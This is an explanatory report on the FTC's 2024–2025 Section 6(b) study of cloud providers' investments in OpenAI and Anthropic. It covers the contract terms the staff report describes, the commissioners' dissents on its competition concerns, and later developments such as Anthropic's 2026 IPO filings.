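# The FTC's Study of AI Investments and Partnerships, 2024 to 2025, and How Its Report Is Used

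## Why the FTC opened the study and what it demanded in January 2024

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection law and, together with the Department of Justice, antitrust law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to answer questions about three partnerships in which a large technology company had invested billions of dollars in a company that builds AI models: Microsoft in OpenAI, Amazon in Anthropic, and Google in Anthropic. The FTC published the resulting report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on 17 January 2025. It is a staff report, so it gives the views of the agency's Office of Technology and not necessarily those of the commissioners who run the FTC. According to its cover, the report does not assess whether anyone broke the law. Critics of circular investment in AI, in which an investor's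 money comes back to it as purchases by the company it invested in, have since cited the report to support their case.

### Cloud providers and AI developers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are AI developers, meaning they build large AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet.

AI developers need a great deal of that computing power to train a model on enormous amounts of data and then to run it each time a user types a prompt, which is called inference. Both require specialised chips that do many calculations in parallel. The chips need data centres, fast networks to pass results between them, cooling systems and a large supply of electricity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected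 the figure to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few companies can build on this scale. Microsoft's capital spending was $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. FTC staff noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had until then rented all their large-scale computing from cloud providers. Some AI developers had waited months for servers with the right chips.

So the cloud provider supplies the AI developer. In these partnerships it also invests in the developer, and it competes with the developer because all three cloud providers build their own AI models.

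| Cloud provider | Invested in | Cloud service | Own AI chips | Own AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Azure | Maia 100 | Phi |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Trainium, Inferentia | Titan, Nova |
| Google | Anthropic | Google Cloud Platform | Tensor Processing Units | Gemini |

Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents servers to it through AWS. AWS also offers Anthropic's Claude models to business customers through a service called Bedrock, alongside Amazon's own Titan models. In a blog post released with the report, FTC staff called this a "triple position as an investor, intermediary, and market participant", but did not settle what advantages it might bring. One of the three cloud providers recorded that its partner still saw it as a competitive threat.

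### What outsiders knew by late 2023

By the end of 2023, the broad outline of these investments was public. The Wall Street Journal's *Tech Giants Spend Billions on AI Startups—and Get Just as Much Back* (Jin and Dotan, 2023) reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were investing billions in AI startups while charging the same startups for cloud services. Some of the startups had promised in return to spend billions on their investor's cloud. Deals by the three cloud providers made up two-thirds of the $27 billion that went to AI startups that year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech AI Spending Outweighs VC Investments* (2023), which cited PitchBook data reported by the Financial Times.

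FTC staff said they opened the study because most of the contract terms remained secret, and press releases and news reports contained too little information about what the partners exchanged and how the partnerships might affect the market.

The FTC also had an older concern, that some deals were escaping its notice. US law requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before certain large mergers and acquisitions. In 2021 the FTC reported that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had completed 616 transactions over nearly a decade without such a notice. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency from 2021 to January 2025, said then that its rules might contain loopholes "enabling deals to fly under the radar". Staff saw the AI partnerships as part of this history, and perhaps as a new way for large technology firms to tie themselves to model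 developers.

The FTC had also asked for public comments on cloud computing in March 2023 and held a panel on it that May. The staff's blog post cites a startup's complaint that it could hardly compete with OpenAI and its $13 billion of funding. A reporter passed this on at an FTC technology summit on 25 January 2024, the day the agency announced its orders, so the complaint came too late to have prompted them.

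### What Section 6(b) compels

The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, a 1914 law. According to the text in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the Commission may require a company to file special reports or "answers in writing to specific questions" about its organisation, business, conduct, practices, management and relations with other companies, and may demand the answers under oath. Recipients can ask the Commission to narrow or cancel an order. If a company fails to comply, the FTC can send it a notice of default and then sue, and after a thirty-day grace period the company owes a penalty for each further day it fails to comply (FTC, 2025).

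An ordinary law enforcement investigation starts from a possible violation. The FTC uses subpoenas or civil investigative demands (orders to produce documents, testimony or written answers) to find out what a company did, and generally keeps the matter private. If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can bring a case before an administrative judge or, for some remedies, in federal court. A 6(b) study needs no specific law enforcement purpose and usually results in a report. On the day the study was announced, O'Brien (2024) wrote in *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership* that antitrust enforcers were "opening an investigation", which was right only in a loose sense.

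The separation is incomplete, though. When the FTC announced the orders, it said that findings from such studies "can help inform future Commission actions". Section 6(f) of the same Act also lets the agency share confidential material with other law enforcement bodies that promise to protect it.

Publication is much more restricted. Section 6(f) allows the FTC to publish material it obtains when doing so serves the public interest, but does not authorize it to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial and financial information. Section 21(d), also in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, permits the release of a study's results subject to the same protection. If the agency decides that a document marked confidential does not qualify, it must give the company at least ten days' notice before disclosing it, and the company can ask a federal court to block the disclosure. In the cover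 letter to the orders, the FTC's secretary assured recipients that the agency would report their confidential information "only on an aggregate or anonymous basis" (Tabor, 2024).

Because of these rules, staff attribute internal documents to "one CSP partner" (CSP stands for cloud service provider) or to "at least one" respondent, and black out names, figures and sometimes whole passages. Readers usually cannot tell whether a line from an internal memo came from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, or whether the other two companies agreed.

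### The orders of January 2024

The commissioners voted 3-0 to send the orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company had 45 days from receipt to respond. Staff later said the agency chose the three partnerships among these companies because they were the largest of their kind, based on public reporting.

Khan said the FTC opened the study to show whether investments and partnerships by dominant companies "risk distorting innovation and undermining fair competition". O'Brien reported that, at the FTC's summit the same day, she raised the possibility that the ties let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access". A few weeks later, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024), she said more specifically that she was looking for evidence that the cloud providers demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their investments.

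The sample order, a template with a blank for the partner's name, contains five requests. In condensed form they are:

1. All agreements for the investment or partnership, including term sheets and side letters, with an explanation of every strategic reason for the deal that the company or its officers, directors or employees had discussed.
2. Evidence of how far the company influenced its partner. This covers decisions about launching, pricing and discontinuing products, about who gets access to them and about hiring, as well as the subjects and dates of regular meetings and any board seats or other oversight rights.
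3. Every analysis, report, study or survey for senior management on the deal's actual or possible impact, whether on competition, on other companies or on the recipient's own market position and investment plans. Work by outside parties counts too.
4. Senior management documents from 1 January 2022 onwards about exclusivity, privileged access, limits on the partner's freedom to set prices and terms, competitive conditions for cloud computing and generative AI (including chips and training data), and the company's willingness or ability to supply others.
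5. Everything the company had given to any other government body, foreign ones included, in an inquiry into the same matters.

The requests covered more than signed contracts. The fourth covered any "agreement or expectation" of exclusivity or privileged access, which would include unwritten understandings. The second covered day-to-day interaction, because an investor without a board seat may still influence what its partner launches and when. None of the five explicitly mentioned cloud spending commitments, despite Khan's interest in them, but the agency could expect to find those in the agreements.

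The request about other governments was relevant because two foreign authorities were already looking into Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. In December 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) invited comments on the partnership, a preliminary step before any formal investigation. In early January 2024 the European Commission said it was checking whether EU merger rules covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The French competition authority followed in February with an inquiry into generative AI that included the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

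The CMA later opened merger inquiries into Microsoft's deal with the startup Inflection AI in July 2024, Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in August and Google's partnership with Anthropic in October. It had closed all three by the time the FTC's report appeared. FTC staff recorded no outcome for the British inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI, or for the European and French inquiries.

### The evidence and its limits

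The five companies supplied documents and written answers through September 2024, and FTC staff added public information up to January 2025. The material is strong evidence of what the partners agreed to and what their managers hoped to gain, because it included the contracts and papers that executives had prepared for their own use. The agency could compare both with the companies' public statements. Internal memos are weaker evidence of how a partnership affected the market, because they record only what their authors believed at the time.

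The published report describes the contracts partly from public sources because staff could not print confidential figures. Its tables of investments and cloud commitments rest on company announcements and newspaper reports, so anyone who cites the FTC for those sums is in many cases indirectly citing the Wall Street Journal. Staff also had only public sources for Amazon's further $4 billion investment in Anthropic in November 2024, which came two months after the companies' submissions ended.

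The FTC sent no orders to competing cloud providers, other AI developers or business customers. The study therefore cannot establish whether a startup lost access to chips because of one of these partnerships, whether customers paid more as a result, or whether OpenAI or Anthropic could have found the same money and servers elsewhere on easier terms. FTC staff wrote that any assessment of the effect on competition would need facts from market participants outside the study, and they warned that their use of the word "market" did not define a market in the antitrust sense. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the study "quick" and "notably narrow in scope", though he accepted that a fast-moving industry may have required this approach. Staff also cautioned against assuming that other partnerships between cloud providers and AI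 developers have the same terms, and a sample of only the three largest gives little basis for that assumption.

The companies' documents indicated that some cloud providers gave their AI partners discounts on computing that were much larger than certain advertised discounts. FTC staff could not tell whether this was favouritism or what any customer of that size could negotiate, because the study did not cover the discounts that cloud providers agree privately with other customers.

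## What the January 2025 report says the contracts contain

Section 4 of the FTC staff report describes the terms of the three partnerships. Staff warned in a footnote to the summary that some terms may not apply to every partnership, though most of the section's headings begin "The partnerships provide" or "The partnerships permit", as if all three had the same terms.

Staff are more exact in the body of the section, where they describe a given term as appearing in "at least one" partnership or in "multiple" partnerships. Their footnotes cite either a public source or a "Respondent Document Submission", which is a document that one of the five companies gave the agency. There are three partnerships, so "multiple" means two or three. Anthropic is in two of them, so any term found in multiple partnerships must apply to at least one of Anthropic's.

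### The investments and what they bought

| | Microsoft-OpenAI | Amazon-Anthropic | Google-Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the AI developer | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's cloud commitment | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's second $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

All of these figures are public. The investments add up to $24.3 billion, though the companies may not have paid all of it by January 2025. Microsoft's total combines $13 billion, which it described in a securities filing as "total funding commitments", with a reported $750 million from October 2024. Google invested $550 million in 2023 and later agreed to invest "up to $2 billion" more. Amazon announced two investments of $4 billion each.

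In return, the cloud providers received a financial stake in the developers. According to press reports that staff cited, Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Staff knew of no public disclosure of Microsoft's exact stake in OpenAI, but noted reports that its share of OpenAI's profits was capped at $92 billion.

Amazon and Google also used convertible notes, which are loans that can later turn into shares. Weber and Levesque, in *Cloud service-AI partnerships*, explain that US law does not require companies to notify the antitrust agencies of such notes until they convert. Microsoft did not notify the agencies either, because its investment did not amount to control under the notification law and OpenAI was exempt as a nonprofit. In April 2026, Amazon's stake still consisted of convertible notes and non-voting preferred stock, together worth about $74 billion on paper (Fortune,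 2026).

Press reports described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, and company documents confirmed it for more than one. FTC staff redacted the details of how it works. According to the press, the shared revenue includes sales through the developer's own API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to send prompts to a model for a fee. A cloud provider that receives a share of those sales earns money even when a customer buys directly from the developer instead of through the provider's cloud.

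Staff wrote in their summary that the partnerships leave open a full acquisition of the developer. Their evidence is internal documents, in which people at some of the companies recognised the possibility and people at others were less receptive to it. Staff did not report any contractual right to buy the developer.

### Cloud commitments and circular spending

The figure for Amazon comes from a September 2023 contract in which Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. According to company documents, the developers could spend the money on training models, answering users' prompts, and storing data.

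FTC staff summarized the commitments as requiring developers to spend "a large portion" of the investment with the investor. This understates Anthropic's reported commitment to Google, which is at least $3 billion, more than Google's reported investment of $2.55 billion. Anthropic would need money from customers or other investors to meet it. Anthropic's $4 billion commitment to Amazon dates from Amazon's first investment and equals it. Staff had no figure for any commitment that came with the second investment, so the share of Amazon's $8 billion total that Anthropic must spend with Amazon is unknown. The ratio of commitment to investment can't be calculated for OpenAI.

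Because of these commitments, staff wrote, the cloud provider is to a significant extent "effectively investing in the partnership through the provision of cloud computing". They called this circular spending, a term they used only twice, in the summary and in Section 4. They described it as one way providers "may have potentially aimed to reduce the magnitude of potential loss". This describes a possible motive related to the provider's risk and does not address whether the spending inflated anyone's revenue.

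The provider risks both the money it pays for its stake and the money it spends on data centres and servers for the developer. According to one provider's internal document, the deal had limited downside because the company expected at least to recover its capital spending. If the developer defaulted, the provider could "resell to others or consume internally" the capacity. FTC staff blacked out the assumption behind this forecast. Even if the forecast was right, reusing the servers would not recover the money paid for the stake.

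At least one of the companies had told the press that cloud commitments were separate from investments, and that one team decided to invest while another negotiated the cloud contract. But staff replied that documents from multiple respondents suggest the companies "may view investments as linked to cloud spending commitments". The first strategic reason one provider listed for its partnership was the opportunity for a large cloud commitment.

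This is good evidence that the provider wanted the cloud business when it invested, but weaker evidence that it made the investment conditional on that business. Two teams could also have worked separately on deals that their superiors saw as a package. Thurrott's *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups* says Microsoft and OpenAI told the FTC that the deals were separate, but FTC staff named no company and cited a statement to the press.

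### An illustrative example

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out interest and tax. A cloud provider pays $4 billion for shares in an AI developer. The developer agrees to spend $4 billion on the provider's cloud over five years, or $0.8 billion a year. For each dollar of cloud services it sells, the provider spends 60 cents on servers, electricity and staff.

| | Developer pays for all five years | Developer fails after two years |
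|---|---|---|
| Provider pays for shares | $4.00 billion | $4.00 billion |
| Provider receives for cloud services | $4.00 billion | $1.60 billion |
| Provider spends on supplying them | $2.40 billion | $0.96 billion |
| Net outlay | $2.40 billion | $3.36 billion |

If the developer survives, the provider has spent a net $2.4 billion on shares it bought for $4 billion. If the developer fails after two years and the shares become worthless, the provider loses $3.36 billion, less whatever it can still earn from the servers. An investor with no cloud business would have lost the full $4 billion. Circular spending therefore reduces the loss, but in this example most of the money is still at risk in the early years. A provider that bought five years' worth of servers at the start would have paid out more by the time of the failure, and would depend more on finding another use for them.

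A discount or a shortage of servers can shrink the benefit. If the provider charges 25% less for the same capacity, its costs rise from 60% to 80% of the price, and its net outlay over five years rises to $3.2 billion. If servers are short and other customers would have bought the same capacity at the same price, the provider would have made its $1.6 billion profit anyway, so the shares effectively cost it $4 billion. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity. The same shortage makes it more believable that a provider could resell the servers if its partner failed.

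### Influence over the developer's decisions

Company documents showed that at least one partnership lets the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer. One gives the provider a say on matters that staff redacted, and at least one entitles the provider to advance notice of important decisions. Staff thought such rights might let a provider influence its partner, but noted that the companies had used them to different extents.

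The UK's CMA was more specific about Google. Its decision on Google's partnership with Anthropic listed a right to be consulted on significant business issues, and to advise and address Anthropic on them. Some of the partnership's terms are in a side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the rights in that letter only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. FTC staff may also have meant Google, but the other partnerships could contain similar rights.

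Staff relied on public sources for their discussion of boards, which covered only Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, when it gave up the seat amid antitrust scrutiny. A spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI at regular meetings. Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards at the same time for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in 2023. Staff did not mention Amazon or Google having a board seat at Anthropic.

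### Exclusivity and parity

The best-known exclusive term was already public. OpenAI named Microsoft its "exclusive cloud provider" in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed this in 2023. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and in 2020 described it as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world. By contrast, Google's supply of computing to Anthropic and its right to distribute Anthropic's models were both non-exclusive, according to the CMA.

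Staff learned from the companies' documents that multiple partnerships restrict how far the developer can share the benefits of the deal with other cloud providers or companies. Some agreements give the partner exclusive or preferential treatment. Others require parity, meaning the developer must treat its partner at least as well as it treats other cloud providers or its own sales channel.

Staff described a parity clause, found in at least one partnership, that "effectively required" the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those on its own API. The developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or attract customers to its own API by offering substantially better models there. The clause therefore limits the developer's ability to build up direct sales. As staff described it, the clause does not rule out launching on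 both channels on the same day, and it does not by itself keep the model off rival clouds.

In an internal document, one provider described the kinds of parity it had sought. Its "core ask" was to receive models and updates at the same time as they became available elsewhere. It also wanted equal features, prices, marketing and sales commissions. Staff did not say how much of this the developer accepted.

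Staff found documents suggesting that developers hoped to reach more business customers by selling through a partner's cloud, and according to one respondent, a developer intended to put its partner's platform ahead of its own services. One cloud provider wrote that its partner's brand had attracted customers to its cloud, and at least one pair of companies negotiated over how they could use each other's names. Microsoft was publicly known to have built OpenAI's models into its search engine and office software, and Amazon reportedly planned to use Claude in its voice assistant, Alexa.

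### Computing, technology and information

Besides money, the developers received computing at discounts that in some cases far exceeded advertised ones. How unusual those discounts were depends on which advertised discounts FTC staff meant, and the two public examples they give differ widely. Google offered about 56% off some AI servers to customers who committed for three years, while an industry guide considered 6% reasonable for a customer spending $1 million a year on AWS.

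According to company documents, multiple partnerships give the provider access to the developer's core assets, such as models, training methods and source code, and in some cases the right to test them or sell products based on them. At least one provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. The documents also show that executives at one provider agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner.

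Some of Microsoft's rights were public. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". The CMA, in the summary of its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI, described an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property with some exceptions, including for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

At least one partnership provides for the companies to exchange employees, who may join the partner's teams, help develop products and spend most of their time there. One respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for sharing information about technology and intellectual property. Developers also met regularly with their providers to fix technical problems, support that might cost an ordinary customer extra.

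At least one provider could see its partner's customer count and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. A respondent described developers' financial information as very sensitive, and providers can use it to decide what to build. One provider wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", which would help it design chips, networks and data centres ahead of its competitors.

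The evidence on training data concerns plans more than completed transfers. At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another was interested in direct access to its partner's data. At least one developer sought, or planned to seek, data from its partner's products, and one provider wrote that its partner would use some of the provider's customer data and traffic. Staff did not say how much data the companies transferred.

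Some of the joint work on chip design was public. Anthropic said it was working with Amazon's chip designers on future versions of Trainium, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to refine and test Microsoft's Maia chip. Multiple providers mentioned such work in their documents as a feature of their partnerships. In at least one partnership, a participant estimated that the work had improved the chips' performance for their price. At least one provider also pursued it to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

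### What the redactions hide

Staff blacked out most of the numbers and conditions that would show how strong these terms are. The public report omits the percentage of shared revenue a provider receives, which of its partner's decisions it has a say in, and the size of the partners' discounts. Anthropic has since had to disclose more because it plans to sell shares to the public. But Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the company had blacked out chip prices, the revenue targets that govern Google's later funding, and the capacity targets that govern Amazon's.

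Because the names are blacked out, readers also cannot tell whether two quotations come from the same company. Weber and Levesque attribute the idea of a "bridge" to one provider and the view of the partnership as an alternative to in-house models to another. Staff's wording allows for that, but also for a single provider whose executives disagreed or changed their minds. Nor can readers reconstruct any one of the three contracts from the published report. The parity clause, the exchanged engineers and the weekly revenue data, for example, may come from different partnerships.

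## The competition concerns, the dissent and what has happened since

Section 5 of the FTC staff report describes three ways the partnerships might affect competition, which it calls "areas to watch". Staff wrote that the partnerships *could* affect access to computing and talent and *could* increase switching costs (the money, time and penalties involved in changing suppliers), but that they *provide* cloud providers with sensitive information. The companies' documents show that the cloud providers received such information. On access and switching costs, staff showed that chips were scarce and the developers' commitments large, but gave no example of a cloud provider refusing servers to its partner's competitor, or of a developer trying to leave a cloud and failing.

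### Access to computing and talent

A cloud provider that owns part of an AI developer gains when that developer does well. It also rents servers to the developer's competitors, so FTC staff thought the provider "might consider limiting access to computing resources" for them.

Whether a provider would profit from refusing servers to its partner's competitors depends on what it gives up. In a hypothetical example, a provider owns 20% of a developer and turns away a competitor's $100 million server order, losing $40 million in profit. The developer would have to become $200 million more valuable for the provider to break even. If servers are so scarce that another customer takes them at the same price, turning the competitor away costs the provider nothing, and it gains from any increase in its partner's value. The concern is therefore strongest during a shortage. But all three providers build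 their own AI models, so they had some reason to hold back servers from competing developers even before they invested in a developer.

Staff also described how a contract that kept a developer from renting computing power elsewhere could hurt startups. Competing cloud companies would lose a very large customer and might not grow enough to become a real alternative, which would leave everyone, including startups, with fewer places to rent.

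There is good evidence of a shortage. One provider complained in an internal document that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" at steep discounts, and that this encouraged hoarding. (GPUs are the chips most AI developers use.) In 2023 a provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of capacity but couldn't commit to long-term deals. Late that year, an AI developer told reporters that servers were impossible to get without an existing contract or payment in advance. Amazon said in October 2024 that it was still short of chips.

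None of this shows that a provider withheld servers to protect its investment, since a provider with too few chips would favour big customers on long contracts even if it had no stake in those customers. The partnerships may still have made the shortage worse for startups, because OpenAI and Anthropic used so much capacity, and FTC staff saw signs that this had happened at times. Staff did not know whether the provider that turned startups away in 2023 was still doing so.

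The report gives less evidence on talent. In their documents, companies called the required standard "exceptionally high" and described key skills as rare, and FTC staff left it as an "open question" whether the partnerships would concentrate skilled people in a few firms. The staff's examples came from other deals, in which the chief executives of the startups Inflection, Character.ai and Adept took senior AI jobs at Microsoft, Google and Amazon respectively in 2024.

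### Switching costs

A developer that has promised to spend billions with one cloud provider has less left to spend with another, and an exclusivity clause can rule out a second provider. FTC staff worried that these terms could turn developers into long-term customers, with effects that outlast the partnership. They also suggested that a developer might accept a longer commitment than it wanted because the provider offered the investment, the servers and the commitment as a package. The developer might then have to stay on that cloud to receive further investment. Providers may also charge egress fees to move data out of their clouds, and AI developers store a lot of data.

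Some of the barriers to switching cloud providers are technical. When FTC staff wrote the report, Amazon and Google offered their AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relied on those chips would have to change chips to leave. Changing chips means rewriting software, because CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, works only with Nvidia's, and AWS's equivalent, Neuron, works only with Amazon's.

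The staff's only historical example was OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure. Staff inferred that the work was still under way 17 months later from a single December 2020 change to OpenAI's public code, labelled "move to azure". The code was for GPT-2, a 2019 model, so the change shows that some work remained but not how long OpenAI's main systems took to move.

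Switching costs alone do not harm competition. A provider might not build a data centre for a developer that could leave at any time, and a developer may want its supply guaranteed.

### Access to sensitive information

Contracts and documents in Section 4 of the report show that cloud providers received their partners' usage and revenue figures, models and methods for developing models. In Section 5, staff added that financial and business information "regularly flowed" to at least one provider, and cited a document that described a developer's revenue forecasts to a board. Staff also quoted a provider that wanted the technical knowledge because it risked missing the chance to develop the necessary intellectual property if it waited for its own models to mature. The provider said a partnership would let it "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining such models.

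In an internal document, one of the five companies described the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. FTC staff quoted only that word and blacked out the source, so readers can't tell whether the document came from a worried developer or from a provider that knew of the worry. The document shows that someone inside a partnership took the risk seriously, but not that any provider copied a partner's research.

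The evidence is firmer that providers use what they learn from selling other companies' models. At least one provider tracked how often customers chose its own models over other companies' and used the figures in business decisions. But it could have done so without investing in any developer. Microsoft offered nearly 1,700 models on Azure in 2024, most of them from companies outside these partnerships, and may have been able to learn from how customers used those too. The partnerships also give providers information that a seller would not normally see, such as revenue from the developer's direct sales.

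A supplier also needs some of this information, because it can't plan a data centre without knowing how much computing its customer will want. Staff did not compare what partners share with what other large cloud customers share. They wrote that the size of any advantage over other cloud companies "may require further evaluation".

### Khan's statement, the dissents and the "found nothing" reading

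In the FTC press release, Lina Khan said the report shed light on how such partnerships "can create lock-in", deprive startups of important inputs and expose sensitive information. "Can" is defensible as a description of how the harm would work, but a quick reader could think staff had found the harm. The cover carried a disclaimer about illegality, and staff wrote on the first page that the report was "not a formal legal or economic analysis". At the start of Section 5, they added that judging the partnerships' effect on competition was beyond the report's scope.

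The commissioners voted 5-0 to let staff publish the report. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak each wrote a statement that the other joined, and both dissented from Section 5. Ferguson argued that the study's speed and narrow scope "should foreclose the drawing of broad conclusions", even about the partnerships. He also argued that the Commission should not have published speculation about the future, and wrote that readers should skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

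Ferguson called AI perhaps the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the large technology companies, and said the FTC must make sure that those companies "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". He was equally worried that heavy regulation would stifle the technology or drive it abroad. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that the report left "no doubt" about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI, and that it deserved policymakers' attention. She suggested that future studies examine whether contracts between such companies restrict consumers' free speech.

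Ferguson's advice to be sceptical is sound for the predictions in Section 5. The section is still worth reading, because it also contains evidence found nowhere else in the report, including the memo about startups and the one about cloning.

The Lexington Institute, a think tank, went further than the two commissioners. In *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, Steidler wrote that the FTC had found "nothing" and that the report had no disturbing findings. He compared Khan to a prosecutor whose indictment makes the front page while the acquittal is buried. He is right that staff identified no violation, but the report was not an acquittal, because staff had said they were not assessing legality. They also found a good deal about the contracts, including the parity clause, though whether those findings are disturbing is a matter of judgement.

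Steidler's evidence that competition is healthy doesn't settle the question either. He cited $178 billion of venture funding for US companies in 2024 and Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot. The funding figure, as he gave it, covers US companies in general, and the three cloud providers' deals had dominated AI startup funding the year before. Gemini's growth shows that Google competes with OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of whether a startup without a cloud provider's backing can get servers.

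### Did the developers become locked in?

Microsoft's exclusivity began to loosen on 21 January 2025, four days after the report came out, when the company announced that OpenAI could use other suppliers for new computing capacity, provided Microsoft had the first chance to supply it. In October 2025 the two companies ended that right too. The same agreement left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake they valued at around $135 billion, and committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure at that point. Days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion, seven-year contract with AWS.

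Anthropic, which already had partnerships with Amazon and Google, added one with Microsoft. According to a timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure.

Much more has become known about Anthropic's contracts since it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The terms below come mainly from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that summarises the filing.

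| Supplier | Commitment reported by January 2025 | Commitment in the 2026 filings | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $4 billion | At least $110.0 billion, through April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | None | At least $44.9 billion, through May 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, though it can cancel undelivered capacity |
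| SpaceX | None | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |

The Google figure is from an amended filing reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The October version gave about $114.5 billion through July 2033. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, used the October figures to give a total of "at least $389.9 billion" for all four suppliers. That overstates what Anthropic must pay, because the SpaceX amount is a maximum and either side can cancel.

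Anthropic can use several clouds at once. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), it told investors that it had spent years building software that distributes its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It is also leasing computing capacity in data centres that outside partners will run for it, so that it depends less on companies it competes with. Google's chips are less tied to Google's cloud than they were, since Anthropic will get them from other suppliers as well as Google between 2028 and 2031. The partnerships have not shut out other cloud companies either, as Anthropic has signed contracts with SpaceX and the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda.

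However, leaving a provider has become far more expensive. Anthropic owes the three large cloud providers their minimum payments whether or not it uses the servers. Amazon's minimum averages about $11 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. If Anthropic moved its work elsewhere, it would generally still have to pay Amazon's minimum as well as the new supplier.

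Later events have also supported one of the staff's more speculative points, that a developer might have to stay on a provider's cloud to receive future investment. Amazon has since agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion more in $5 billion installments, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon.

So the developers gained suppliers and took on much larger obligations to each. Lock-in usually means that a customer wants to leave a supplier but can't afford to, and neither developer has publicly said it wants to leave. Anthropic may have signed long contracts because it feared running short of servers, and it should have been in a stronger position to negotiate them because several of the world's largest companies were competing for its business.

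Anthropic also still depends on cloud providers for sales. Their marketplaces, where they sell other companies' software and models, supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A developer that left a major cloud provider could lose customers as well as access to its servers.

Anthropic also warned investors about the other two areas to watch. It wrote that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its business that would help them compete with it. The warning shows that Anthropic, the developer in two of the three partnerships, considers these concerns plausible enough to disclose. It isn't evidence that either has happened, because companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

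FTC staff had said the partnerships left open a full takeover by a cloud provider. That now looks harder in Anthropic's case. Its agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, and the cap has kept $6.2 billion of Amazon's loans from converting into shares. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the founders' votes are a bigger obstacle to a takeover. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and a separate trust will choose most of the board.

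### What the FTC did next

Ferguson became chair of the FTC in January 2025, days after he had told readers to skip Section 5. The agency has announced no case, settlement or second study based on the report. To bring a case, it would need evidence from competitors and customers, which the study lacked, and it would have to address the companies' reasons for the terms. Minna Naranjo, a partner at the law firm Morgan Lewis, said in PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays* (2026) that where competitors collaborate, the key question is whether a restriction is "reasonably necessary" to achieve a legitimate benefit. Microsoft, for example, could argue that it would not have built OpenAI a supercomputer without exclusivity.

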